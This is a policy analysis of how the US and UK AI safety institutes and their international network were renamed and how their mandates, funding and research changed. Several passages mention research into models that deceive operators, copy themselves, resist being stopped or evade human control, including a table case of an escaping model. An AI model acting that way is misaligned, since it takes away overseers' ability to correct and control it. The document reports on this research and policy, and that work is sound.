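Trump's Executive Order 14347 of 5 September 2025 gave the Department of Defense an "additional secondary title", "Department of War". It allowed the secretary, Pete Hegseth, to use "Secretary of War" in official correspondence, public communications, ceremonies and non-statutory documents. References to the Department of Defense in statutes remained controlling until Congress changed them. The order also gave Hegseth 60 days to recommend how to make the change permanent, including the legislation required.

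The original Department of War ran the army. In 1947 Congress turned it into the Department of the Army and created a separate Department of the Air Force. The 1947 act put the services under a new National Military Establishment, which Congress made an executive department and renamed the Department of Defense in 1949. Trump therefore gave the whole department a name that had once belonged to one of its parts, and the renaming changed none of the department's powers.

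Both orders cover non-statutory documents, leave statutes unchanged and call for a proposal within 60 days. But the 2025 order added a title that officials could use alongside the legal one, whereas the 2026 order is meant to end the use of the old term. The 2025 order also concerned a department's proper name, which is set by statute. The 2026 order concerns "artificial intelligence", a common noun that has a statutory definition but that people outside government will keep using in their own way.

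Republican supporters introduced bills in both houses of Congress in September 2025 to make "Department of War" the department's legal name. Congress left the change out of the annual defence act that Trump signed that December, which still referred to the Department of Defense. By then the department had changed its website and the signs on its leaders' offices, so most visitors saw only the new name. Every law that gave the department money or authority still used the old one.

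### The cost of a new name

Cost estimates for the Department of War name vary widely because they assume different amounts of work. In January 2026, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the order could cost a few million dollars if the department applied it modestly and up to $125 million if it applied it broadly and quickly. The office said a change in statute could cost hundreds of millions, depending on how Congress and the department carried it out. NBC News had reported in November 2025 that the total could reach $2 billion, citing people briefed on the possible cost.

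The lower figures fit past experience better. In 2022 a commission that Congress had set up to remove Confederate names from military property estimated that renaming more than a thousand items, including nine army bases as well as ships, streets and buildings, would cost about $62.5 million. The cost of renaming depends as much on timing as on the number of items. Replacing signs and stationery as they wear out adds little expense, but replacing them all by a deadline means throwing away usable stock and taking staff from other work.

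An AI safety institute has few signs to replace, so renaming it mainly takes up staff time and confuses people who look for its earlier work under the wrong name. The "Super Intelligence" order creates similar work and confusion much more widely. Wiley Rein warns of a gap between federal terminology and the language of international standards, state laws and companies' compliance programmes. A supplier that reads "SI" in a federal contract notice has to check whether it means the same systems as "AI" in its own policies, although under the present definition it usually will.

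### Ministers and departments in Britain

British governments can rename departments, and the units inside them, without an Act of Parliament. The prime minister decides which departments exist and what they are called, using powers that formally belong to the Crown.

Many reorganisations also avoid legislation because British Acts usually give powers to "the Secretary of State" without specifying which one, and in law any secretary of state can exercise them. A prime minister can therefore move most responsibilities between secretaries of state by announcement.

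Powers that an Act gives to a particular minister need a formal transfer. Under the Ministers of the Crown Act 1975, the government can move them with a transfer of functions order, which the monarch makes on ministers' advice. The order can also transfer property, contracts and pending court cases along with the powers. Either house of Parliament can normally annul it, and an order that dissolves a department needs the approval of both. When a minister's title changes, an order under the same Act can substitute the new title in existing Acts, contracts and legal proceedings. In the United States, a reference clause in a statute does the same for a renamed agency.

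Legal changes often come after the political announcement. Rishi Sunak announced the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in February 2023, and an order that spring gave its secretary of state the separate legal personality needed to hold property and make contracts. Creating a department costs more than changing a name. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, puts the cost of a new department at about £15 million in the first year, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity.

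A body that Parliament has created by name is harder to change. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 provides for abolishing the office of Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, and transferring its functions to a new Information Commission. The names are nearly the same, but in law the new body replaces the old one, and ministers needed an Act to make the change.

The UK institute held no statutory powers of its own, so its move in July 2026 did not require a transfer of functions order, and a later prime minister could close it without an Act of Parliament.

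## The US institute's assigned tasks under three names

Officials have described the US institute's tasks in announcements, a strategy document and a web page, but no statute sets them out. Officials can rewrite these documents as easily as they can change the institute's name. When Secretary Lutnick renamed the institute in June 2025, he also issued a new list of tasks. When the institute took its third name in autumn 2026, NIST kept his list and changed little more than "AI" to "SI".

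### The tasks of the AI Safety Institute

The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the institute during the Bletchley summit and assigned it to lead the government's "efforts on AI safety and trust". Its staff would help develop standards for the "safety, security, and testing" of AI models, write standards for "authenticating AI-generated content", and provide places where researchers could "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts". They would also work with similar institutes in allied countries and help the department with the duties President Biden had given it that week in Executive Order 14110.

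The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) described the institute's tasks in more detail. The institute would produce guidelines and benchmarks for "evaluating and mitigating dangerous capabilities" and carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave. It would also write technical guidance for regulators "considering rulemaking and enforcement" on subjects such as watermarking AI-generated content so that people can recognise it. A law firm's summary, Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), also lists algorithmic discrimination and privacy among the institute's subjects. "Safety" therefore covered a hiring program that rejects applicants because of their race as well as a model that helps someone build a weapon.

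In May 2024 NIST published the institute's strategic vision, based on the principles that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety" and that "AI safety depends on science". The institute's goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread safe practices, and support the people and organisations working on both.

National security was already a large part of the work. In August 2024 the institute signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. That November it set up TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a taskforce of government agencies, to test models in fields such as cybersecurity and nuclear, chemical and biological security. NIST's announcement of the taskforce cited both national security and "public safety" as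 concerns.

### The list of June 2025

Lutnick's statement contained six tasks. The table compares them with the earlier texts and with the institute's web page of autumn 2026.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute, 2023–2024 | CAISI, June 2025 | CAISSI, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall role | Lead government "efforts on AI safety and trust" | "Industry's primary point of contact" for testing and joint research | Same |
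| Guidelines and standards | Standards for the "safety, security, and testing" of models | Guidelines to "measure and improve the security of AI systems"; help with voluntary standards | Same, for "SI systems" |
| Agreements with developers | Signed in August 2024, but absent from the founding announcement | "Establish voluntary agreements" | Same |
| Dangerous capabilities | Evaluate and mitigate them, including by red-teaming | Unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" | Same |
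| Safety research | "Advance the science of AI safety" | None | None |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authentication; guidance on watermarking | None | None |
| Discrimination and privacy | Guidance on both | None | None |
| Regulation | Technical guidance for regulators | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments | Same |
| Foreign AI systems | None | Assess adversaries' systems, including for backdoors; track international competition | Same |
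| Other US agencies | Work "in coordination with federal agencies" | Develop methods and run tests with named agencies, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security | Same |
| Other countries | Work with similar institutes in allied nations | Represent US interests and ensure "US dominance" of AI standards | Same, for "SI standards" |

Model testing fared best in the change. The institute already had agreements with developers, but its founding announcement had not mentioned them. The June 2025 list made them an official task. The TRAINS taskforce already covered the list's three fields (cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons), and it had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026. Chemical testing has continued under the third name. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies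 judge the risks of AI models in chemistry.

The word "safety" appears in the U.S. Department of Commerce statement only as part of the institute's old name. Lutnick's list left out the science of AI safety, the authentication of AI-generated content, discrimination, privacy, and guidance for regulators. He also told the centre to focus on "demonstrable" risks, whereas the founding announcement referred to "emerging" ones. This change may matter more than the loss of any single subject, because a centre that focuses on demonstrable risks has less reason to look for risks no one has yet shown to exist, including those from models two generations ahead. The wording still leaves room for other risks, because "such as" introduces the three fields as examples.

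Leaving a subject off the list did not forbid anyone to work on it, and other parts of NIST could take it up. For example, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that NIST consider turning an existing programme for evaluating deepfakes into a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark for forensic use. The recommendation does not mention the institute.

The additions concerned other countries. The centre now had to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, study how widely people adopt foreign systems, and assess the state of international competition. It also had to look for backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' systems. The department named the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs its export controls, as one of the centre's regular partners.

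Opposing foreign regulation is a different kind of work from testing, and the two could conflict. If the centre found a serious danger in an American model, a foreign government could cite the finding as a reason to regulate that model, and the centre would be expected to argue against the regulation as one of its assigned tasks.

Lutnick justified the changes by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone. Its assigned task closest to either was writing guidance for regulators, and that task was dropped.

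### "SI" for "AI"

In autumn 2026, the institute's NIST page lists the six tasks in the same order as Lutnick's statement and in almost the same words. Apart from the new terminology, the main difference is that the centre now works with "NIST staff", rather than specifically with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, to help industry develop voluntary standards and to promote American standards abroad. This leaves the centre free to choose its partners within the agency.

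That edit came before the second renaming and was unrelated to it. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* preserves a copy of the page from 20 March 2026, more than six months before the centre became CAISSI, and that copy already has "NIST staff" in both places. NIST therefore changed the wording between June 2025 and March 2026.

The opening sentence and six tasks on the autumn page match the March copy except for the centre's name and nine places where "SI" has replaced "AI". Executive Order 14434 did not change the legal definition, so the tasks cover the same systems as before. In the task list, NIST still calls the Pentagon the Department of Defense, a year after Trump gave it a second title.

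The list of six tasks also does not show who directs the work. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the centre were informally reporting to a White House office, an arrangement the list does not mention.

### New instructions for research partners

The institute has also worked through a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement with NIST, which sets out what each side will contribute. In November 2023 NIST opened the consortium to "all organizations interested in AI safety", and more than 200 had joined by its launch in February 2024.

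In March 2025, while the institute still had its first name, NIST sent members a revised agreement. WIRED reported that the new version dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST wanted from members and asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias". It also removed wording about tools for authenticating content and labelling synthetic content, and gave one working group the new task of developing testing tools to strengthen America's global position in AI.

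These instructions applied to outside partners, not the institute's own staff, but they dropped several of the subjects that Lutnick left off his list three months later.

The consortium kept "safety" in its name until May 2026, almost a year after the institute's name changed. FedScoop attributed the new name and altered scope to a recommendation in the Action Plan. Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST required them to sign an amendment accepting the changes.

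The restarted consortium has six task groups. One covers risks and impacts, and another covers the bias and limitations of generative tools, so members may still study some harms to society. NIST also brought back the earlier consortium's group on chemical and biological security.

### What the AI Action Plan added

The White House published the Action Plan on 23 July 2025, seven weeks after the first renaming. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a full-text copy in a database of AI policy documents, contains 16 different recommended actions that name the centre, one of which appears twice. Some repeat tasks from Lutnick's list, and others go well beyond it.

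| Recommended action | The centre's part | On the June 2025 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate frontier models for national security risks | Leads | Yes |
| Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' systems | Leads | Yes |
| Evaluate Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship | Leads for the Commerce Department | In part |
| Help American developers protect their technology from hackers and insiders | Shares the lead with defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies | In part |
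| Bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to discuss evaluations | Convenes the meetings | No |
| Publish guidelines for agencies that run their own evaluations | Contributes as part of NIST | In part |
| Fund work on interpretability, control and robustness | Works with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the National Science Foundation | No |
| Set technical standards for high-security AI data centres | Contributes as part of NIST | No |
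| Include AI in standards for responding to incidents | Contributes as part of NIST | No |

The research programme on interpretability, control and robustness is the most surprising entry. Interpretability is the study of how a model produces its answers, and control research looks for ways to keep a system within limits even if it behaves badly. Many researchers would call both AI safety. The plan justifies the programme by the needs of defence and national security, where officials must be able to predict what a system will do. AI safety, which had disappeared from the institute's tasks in June, therefore partly returned in July without being called that.

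The plan did not bring back the work on social harms. It directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The institute's original job had included putting that framework into practice.

These actions are recommendations, so they have less force than an executive order. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, welcomed the section on evaluating frontier models for national security risks but said the plan's value would depend on later orders and on what agencies did. NIST treated at least one recommendation as an instruction, writing that President Trump had "tasked" the centre, through the plan, to work with leading American developers. The centre has since published practices for responding to incidents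 during the training and testing of AI models, which fits another of the plan's actions.

NIST did not add any of this to the six tasks on the centre's web page, so the page omits the centre's part in interpretability research and in standards for data centres.

### What Executive Order 14409 left out

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on early access to models, deals with testing frontier models before release but does not name the institute. It puts the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency) in charge of this work. They must consult several other officials, including the secretary of commerce, who takes part through the director of NIST.

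The three departments had 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations and deciding when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". By the same deadline, they had to set up the voluntary framework for early access to such models. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting specified officials, none of whom are from the Commerce Department.

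NIST's director could ask the institute to help, and its experience testing models would be a good reason to do so. But the order does not require this, and the classified process falls outside the "unclassified evaluations" that Lutnick told the institute to lead. The order may even have reduced the institute's role without changing its list of tasks, because the NSA is now formally responsible for cyber testing that overlaps with the institute's own.

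There is no public account of how the agencies have divided the work in practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order does not make clear what role each organisation has in technical work such as benchmarking, and that it relies on existing funds. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised the voluntary framework in August 2026 but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether it gives the institute a task.

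### Did losing the word "safety" narrow the mandate?

The argument that it did can be set out in four premises.

1. The institute has no statute, so its mandate consists of what officials have written about it, including its name.
2. In the founding documents "safety" was a broad term, which allowed staff to take up a new kind of harm without waiting for a new instruction.
3. In June 2025 Lutnick removed that word from the name and put "standards" and "innovation" in its place.
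4. Staff who want to study a harm unrelated to security now need some other text to justify the work, and his list does not supply one.

If all four hold, the institute's mandate covers less than it did, and the missing word is part of the reason.

The founding documents support the claim that "safety" had a broad meaning, and the June 2025 list concentrates on security. The Congressional Research Service also sees an "apparent shift" in federal policy from AI safety to AI security, although it uses the terms more narrowly than the institute's founders did. Its examples are making AI follow human values (safety) and protecting AI from cyberattacks (security), neither of which covers discrimination or a model that helps someone make a chemical weapon.

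The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because Lutnick changed the name and the tasks in the same statement, and the new list of tasks could account for the whole effect. Staff would have lost the same subjects if he had issued his six tasks but kept the name AI Safety Institute. If he had changed only the name, the institute would still have had the task of writing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, which suits a Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

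Some of the narrowing took place before the institute was renamed in June 2025. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January, ending the presidential instructions that the institute had been founded to help carry out. In March, NIST removed "AI safety" from its partners' agreement.

The name that officials abandoned in May 2025 is weaker evidence for the same point. The draft that Axios described combined a new name with largely the old tasks, including international work, which suggests that officials considered the name and the tasks separately. But nobody published the draft, so it is impossible to tell how closely its tasks matched the founding texts or the list that Lutnick issued days later.

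Some supporters of the institute saw continuity even in the final version. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That description is fair if the core mission was testing advanced models for national security risks, but it fits the work on discrimination and synthetic content much less well.

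The second renaming shows that an institute can change its name without changing its tasks, but it cannot show whether the word "safety" had an effect of its own, because the first renaming had removed that word 16 months earlier.

A name could still affect how people read the vaguer parts of a task list. An evaluator who reads "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity" must decide what else counts. In a body called the AI Safety Institute, a proposal to study whether chatbots encourage self-harm would have seemed an obvious addition. In a centre for standards and innovation, a manager could more easily reject it as somebody else's job. This effect is plausible, but confirming it would take records of the proposals that staff made and managers refused, not just official texts.

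The reply is the stronger argument on the documents alone. The mandate did narrow, and the rewritten tasks are enough to explain it. A future secretary of commerce could restore the work on AI-generated content by adding a seventh task to the list, without changing the name.

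## From safety to security in the UK institute and the international network

The British government replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name in February 2025 and promised that the institute's work would stay the same. Whether that promise was realistic depends partly on what the two words mean, which specialists dispute.

### What "safety" and "security" cover

One way to distinguish safety from security is by whether anyone intended the harm. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its ability to withstand deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They illustrate the difference with a checksum, a short number computed from a message. It lets the recipient notice if noise on the line has corrupted the text, but not if someone has altered it on purpose,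 because that person can compute a new checksum to match. Detecting deliberate changes takes a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car can be safe in normal traffic but open to remote hacking, and a medical AI system can be well protected against data theft but harm patients because it is biased.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety work, which protects the outside world from the system, from security work, which protects the system from attackers. The two fields also estimate risk differently. Safety engineers can use past data to estimate how often a fault will occur by accident. That estimate means little once there is an attacker, since a fault that happens by accident one time in a million may happen every time if somebody knows how to trigger it. Governments have long treated nuclear safety (accidents)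 and nuclear security (malicious acts) as separate subjects in negotiations and treaties.

The British government started from a broader definition of safety. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating "harms from AI", which could be "deliberate or accidental". It defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt, damage or steal them. Using a chatbot to help make a poison was therefore a safety problem. The paper put both safety and security within the institute's scope.

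When Peter Kyle renamed the institute, he used "security" in a third sense, to mean national security and protection from crime. He was therefore mainly concerned with people who would use AI to attack the country, rather than people who would attack an AI system. Under the 2023 definitions, most of the risks he listed were safety risks. The table applies these meanings to four cases.

| Case | Safety, as defined in 2023 | Security of the AI system | Security, as Kyle used it in 2025 |
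|---|---|---|---|
| Accident: a self-driving car hits a pedestrian it failed to recognise | Yes | No | Not normally |
| Deliberate misuse: a criminal uses a chatbot to plan a cyberattack | Yes | Only if the criminal also attacks the model, for example by breaking its safeguards | Yes |
| Biased decision: a hiring program marks down applicants because of their race | Yes | No | No |
| Escape: a model copies itself to other computers and resists attempts to stop it | Yes | Not unless an attacker caused it | Yes, as a possible future risk |

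The government uses both "safety" and "security" to cover deliberate misuse, but only "safety" to cover ordinary accidents and biased decisions. Lin and colleagues would exclude deliberate misuse from safety, because they define safety as covering only unintended harm.

A model that escapes its operators' control is the hardest case to classify as safety or security. Qi and colleagues list "uncontrolled rogue AIs" under safety because the danger comes from the system itself. But such a model would behave much like an attacker, looking for weak points in the systems that contain it. The people guarding against it would have to plan for the worst case, as security engineers do, so it is also fairly reasonable to call it a security risk.

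### What Kyle announced

Kyle announced the new name in Munich a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. According to the UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name would reflect the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

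The government also had an economic reason, as it expected the institute to raise public confidence in AI, which would encourage businesses to adopt it. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" but argued that Britain would get the benefits of AI only if it dealt with the risks.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons committee on science and technology, that the change matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute". He gave no evidence of what the public expected. He also ruled out bias and freedom of speech as subjects for the institute. In a written statement to Parliament the same day, Kyle (2025) said his department handled bias elsewhere, naming the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported new ways of reducing bias and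 discrimination, and its work on AI assurance, which was meant to ensure safe and responsible adoption of AI across the economy.

The main addition was a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. One of its first subjects was how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. Kyle instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not they had been released openly. This partly repeated the founding paper, which already included open-source systems.

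"The work of the AI Security Institute won't change," Kyle said in the press release announcing the new team. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle also told Parliament that some future risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. That statement left room for research on loss of control, although it was not among his main examples.

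The press release also covered an agreement by the government's Sovereign AI unit to work with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The institute was not a party to this agreement, but the agreement made one part of the government a partner of a company whose models another part tested.

### Had the institute always focused on security?

Kyle told Parliament that the new name suited "the priorities that they have always focused on". This is fair for the work on weapons and cyberattacks, the first of four evaluation priorities in the founding paper, but wrong about bias. The second priority, societal impacts, included "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination", and the paper suggested that the institute might develop ways to find bias in training data. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the institute's job as exploring all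 the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI.

The government therefore assigned the institute work on bias in 2023 and removed it from the mandate in 2025. The mandate alone does not show how much of this work staff did in between. If they did little, the exclusion narrowed the mandate without much effect on the institute's daily work, and Kyle described the team's habits more accurately than its remit.

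The AI Security Institute now lists seven examples of its research areas on its website. The table compares them with the subjects in the founding paper and with Kyle's statements.

| Subject in the 2023 founding paper | Ministers' position in February 2025 | Matching research areas on the current website |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse for cyberattacks and weapons | Main focus, along with crime | Cyber misuse |
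| Weaknesses in models' safeguards | Not listed separately | Safeguards |
| Loss of control | A possible future risk | Alignment; control; autonomy |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Not listed | Human influence |
| Wider effects on society | Not listed | Societal resilience |
| Bias and discrimination | Excluded | None |

The list on the website only gives examples, so the absence of biological weapons and the criminal misuse team proves little. The absence of bias is stronger evidence because it matches what Kyle said. His exclusion of speech is less clear-cut, because the institute still studies how AI systems could change people's views and reduce their autonomy. That work is close to questions about speech, although it does not involve deciding what people may say.

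The institute's description of its mission has barely changed. On its first anniversary, the AI Safety Institute aimed to give governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". On its government web page, the AI Security Institute now aims to give them "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The current version contains neither "safety" nor "security" outside the institute's name. It was already in use by July 2025, when Feryal Clark, then the junior minister for AI, used almost the same words to explain the remit to Parliament (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute*).

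### Work on loss of control

Loss of control means people can no longer effectively constrain what an AI system does. The founding paper proposed testing for abilities that could lead to it, such as deceiving operators, copying itself without help and adapting to attempts to intervene. If the move to "security" had narrowed the institute's work to threats from criminals and hostile states, this research would have been the most likely to be cut back.

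Instead it has continued, and three of the seven research areas on the institute's website are about it: control, alignment and autonomy. Alignment research studies how reliably AI systems behave as intended and how to improve this. Autonomy research measures whether models can carry out AI research, copy themselves or evade attempts to control them.

The institute also funds other researchers to work on these problems through a consortium called the Alignment Project. In March 2026, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, told Parliament that the project was distributing up to £27 million for methods of building AI systems that follow people's goals "without unintended or harmful behaviours" (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). This is safety research even by the narrow definition that Lin and colleagues use. The £27 million should not be read as the institute's own spending,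 because several funders contribute to the consortium.

Narayan was asked how his department defined loss of control and whether other departments used the same definition. He gave no definition, but said that many experts took the possibility seriously and that the institute was studying models' ability to evade human control and their tendency to take misaligned actions. Without an agreed definition, Parliament cannot easily judge whether the institute is covering the subject well.

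The separate Challenge Fund, announced under the institute's new name, covered both safety and security. It offered grants of up to £200,000 from a total of £5 million. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* described it as funding research into security threats, but the examples included protecting critical systems from failure, which can happen without an attacker.

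In May 2026 the AI Security Institute published a report on whether AI systems will become harder to oversee. It examined how well current oversight methods would work as models improve and how those methods could deteriorate. Six months later two of the institute's leaders, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, raised the institute's concerns with the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

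A letter to Burnham said that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be good enough for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and the letter warned that systems able to improve themselves without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". On 30 November, Burnham quoted to a parliamentary committee the signatories' conclusion that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they remained "highly uncertain".

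The 2023 paper had already proposed tracking whether people could use AI systems to create more powerful ones, which might lead to very rapid progress. The letter is better evidence of continuity than ministers' general assurances, because it gives the institute's own judgement on a specific danger. The grants and the oversight report are stronger evidence still, because they show the institute committing money and staff time to the subject.

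### Published tests

Cyberattacks feature heavily in the institute's recent publications. In spring 2026 it evaluated the cyber abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found the model among the strongest it had tested. It also reported that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete by themselves had been doubling every few months, and that the pace was increasing.

This emphasis suits an institute with "security" in its name, but it would probably have grown under the old name too, because the founding paper already listed cyberattacks among the first abilities to test, and models have since become much better at carrying them out.

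The institute still tests models before their release. In a House of Lords debate in June 2026, a minister said it was one of a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's models (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Narayan had told Parliament in March that the institute's tests had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities that developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, fixed before release. He gave no figure, so his statement does not show whether the rate has changed since the renaming.

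In May 2026 the institute also began working with Microsoft to test high-risk capabilities and safeguards and to study how society can cope with AI, a subject that goes beyond crime and national security. The announcement described the purpose as strengthening "frontier AI safety", more than a year after the institute had removed "safety" from its name.

### Money and staff

The institute's funding has stayed about the same since it changed its name. The 2025 Spending Review, which set government budgets for several years, allocated it £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. This came from £2 billion for AI over the four financial years from 2026–27 to 2029–30, as Highways Magazine reported. The institute's share averages £60 million a year, close to the £66 million a year listed on its website.

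In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million for the institute to test new AI systems, carry out research and develop technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If the money covers the same four years, it raises the total by half, to £360 million, or an average of £90 million a year. The same package gave £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, whose job is to detect biological threats, not to test AI models.

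It is harder to say whether the institute is better funded than it was as the AI Safety Institute. The founding paper committed the government to continuing the 2024–25 funding of its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. The paper did not give the annual amount. The £100 million the taskforce received in 2023 was an initial investment, so comparing it with a yearly budget would be misleading.

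The institute has more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy, operations and strategy staff. This figure may be out of date, because it comes from an undated web page that still places the institute in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, months after the prime minister moved it to the Cabinet Office. The founding paper gave no headcount for comparison.

The institute's leadership offers better evidence of continuity. Hogarth is still the chair, and Burnikell, now chief strategy officer, has been there since the beginning. The institute has also become closer to the prime minister. De Zoete, its director, and Jade Leung, its vice-chair, have both been the prime minister's AI adviser. Leung is also a security adviser to the AI Taskforce. According to the UK government in July 2026, Burnham's reorganisation gave a body of that name the job of leading government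 strategy on AI, including its use for economic growth. These connections may make the government more likely to listen when the institute has bad news, but they could also make it harder for the institute to publish findings that conflict with the government's plans for growth.

### Critics' objections and the answers to them

On the day Kyle announced the change, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". In *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), the group acknowledged that a new name might be only a new name, but saw this one as a sign of changing views about AI risks. It explained that "safety" usually refers to preventing harm in general, while "security" tends to imply an adversary.

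Kyle replied that the institute would still consider risks from the models themselves. The institute's later work on loss of control supports him. Critics of the decision on bias have a stronger case, because the institute has not resumed its work on bias. The Register, a technology news site, summed up the new policy as "Enjoy your biased, racist AI", provided that nobody used it for terrorism or sex crimes. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* quoted the remark.

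The official answer to the objection about bias was that other programmes in Kyle's department covered it. Even in February 2025 this was only a partial answer, because the founding paper had proposed testing the most advanced models for bias before and after release. Neither the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds technical solutions, nor general work on AI assurance obviously does the same job. The answer became weaker in July 2026, when Burnham broke up the department. The government's fact sheet on the reorganisation states where the institute and AI strategy would go, but does not mention the Fairness Innovation Challenge or AI assurance. Either may have continued elsewhere, but it is no longer clear from Kyle's explanation which officials are responsible.

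Others object that the institute achieves too little in the field that Kyle added. Westminster Brief reports that the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons in May 2026 that the institute's testing before release had not stopped Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach to testing, just after the minister had described the institute as working alongside mandatory regulation.

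The founding paper stated that the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would have no responsibility for decisions to release a model. This explains why the institute could not block Grok, but it does not answer Dodds's argument that somebody should have the power to do so. Her objection concerns the institute's legal powers and would apply equally under its old name.

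### The international network drops "safety"

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its founding statement, International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), names ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They described themselves as technical organisations that aimed "to advance AI safety".

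The network took a longer name, without "safety" in it, in December 2025: the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025), the UK institute announced the change on 8 December, the week after members met in San Diego. Britain became the network's coordinator at the same time. The UK government explained in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the group was refocusing to reflect its long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

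It is unclear which member first proposed the change. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes, so both had a reason to want a different name for the network. But Britain's role in announcing the decision does not show that it proposed the change.

The new title also avoids a choice between "safety" and "security". Those words indicate the kind of harm an institute works on, whereas "measurement" and "evaluation" describe methods that members can use to study either a biased decision or a model's ability to write malicious software. This may have made the name easier for governments with different priorities to accept, although it also gives outsiders less idea of which risks the network studies.

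The network's membership did not change when it was renamed. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) listed the same ten members, including the United States, whose government had already turned against the language of AI safety.

The effect on joint work is less certain. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network as having "re-focused" on the science behind AI evaluation. The members later met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice, which the institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* introduces. These publications show that cooperation on methods has continued, but they do not show whether the members now test models together more or less often than under the old name, because institutes can agree on how to run a test without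 running one jointly.

### Countries that chose "safety"

Not all governments followed Britain and the United States in dropping the word "safety". Australia chose it for its institute nine months after Britain dropped it and weeks before the network did. Japan and Canada had chosen it earlier. Canada's institute is the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, or CAISI. The American centre adopted the same abbreviation in June 2025, so a reference to "CAISI" from that period can mean either body.

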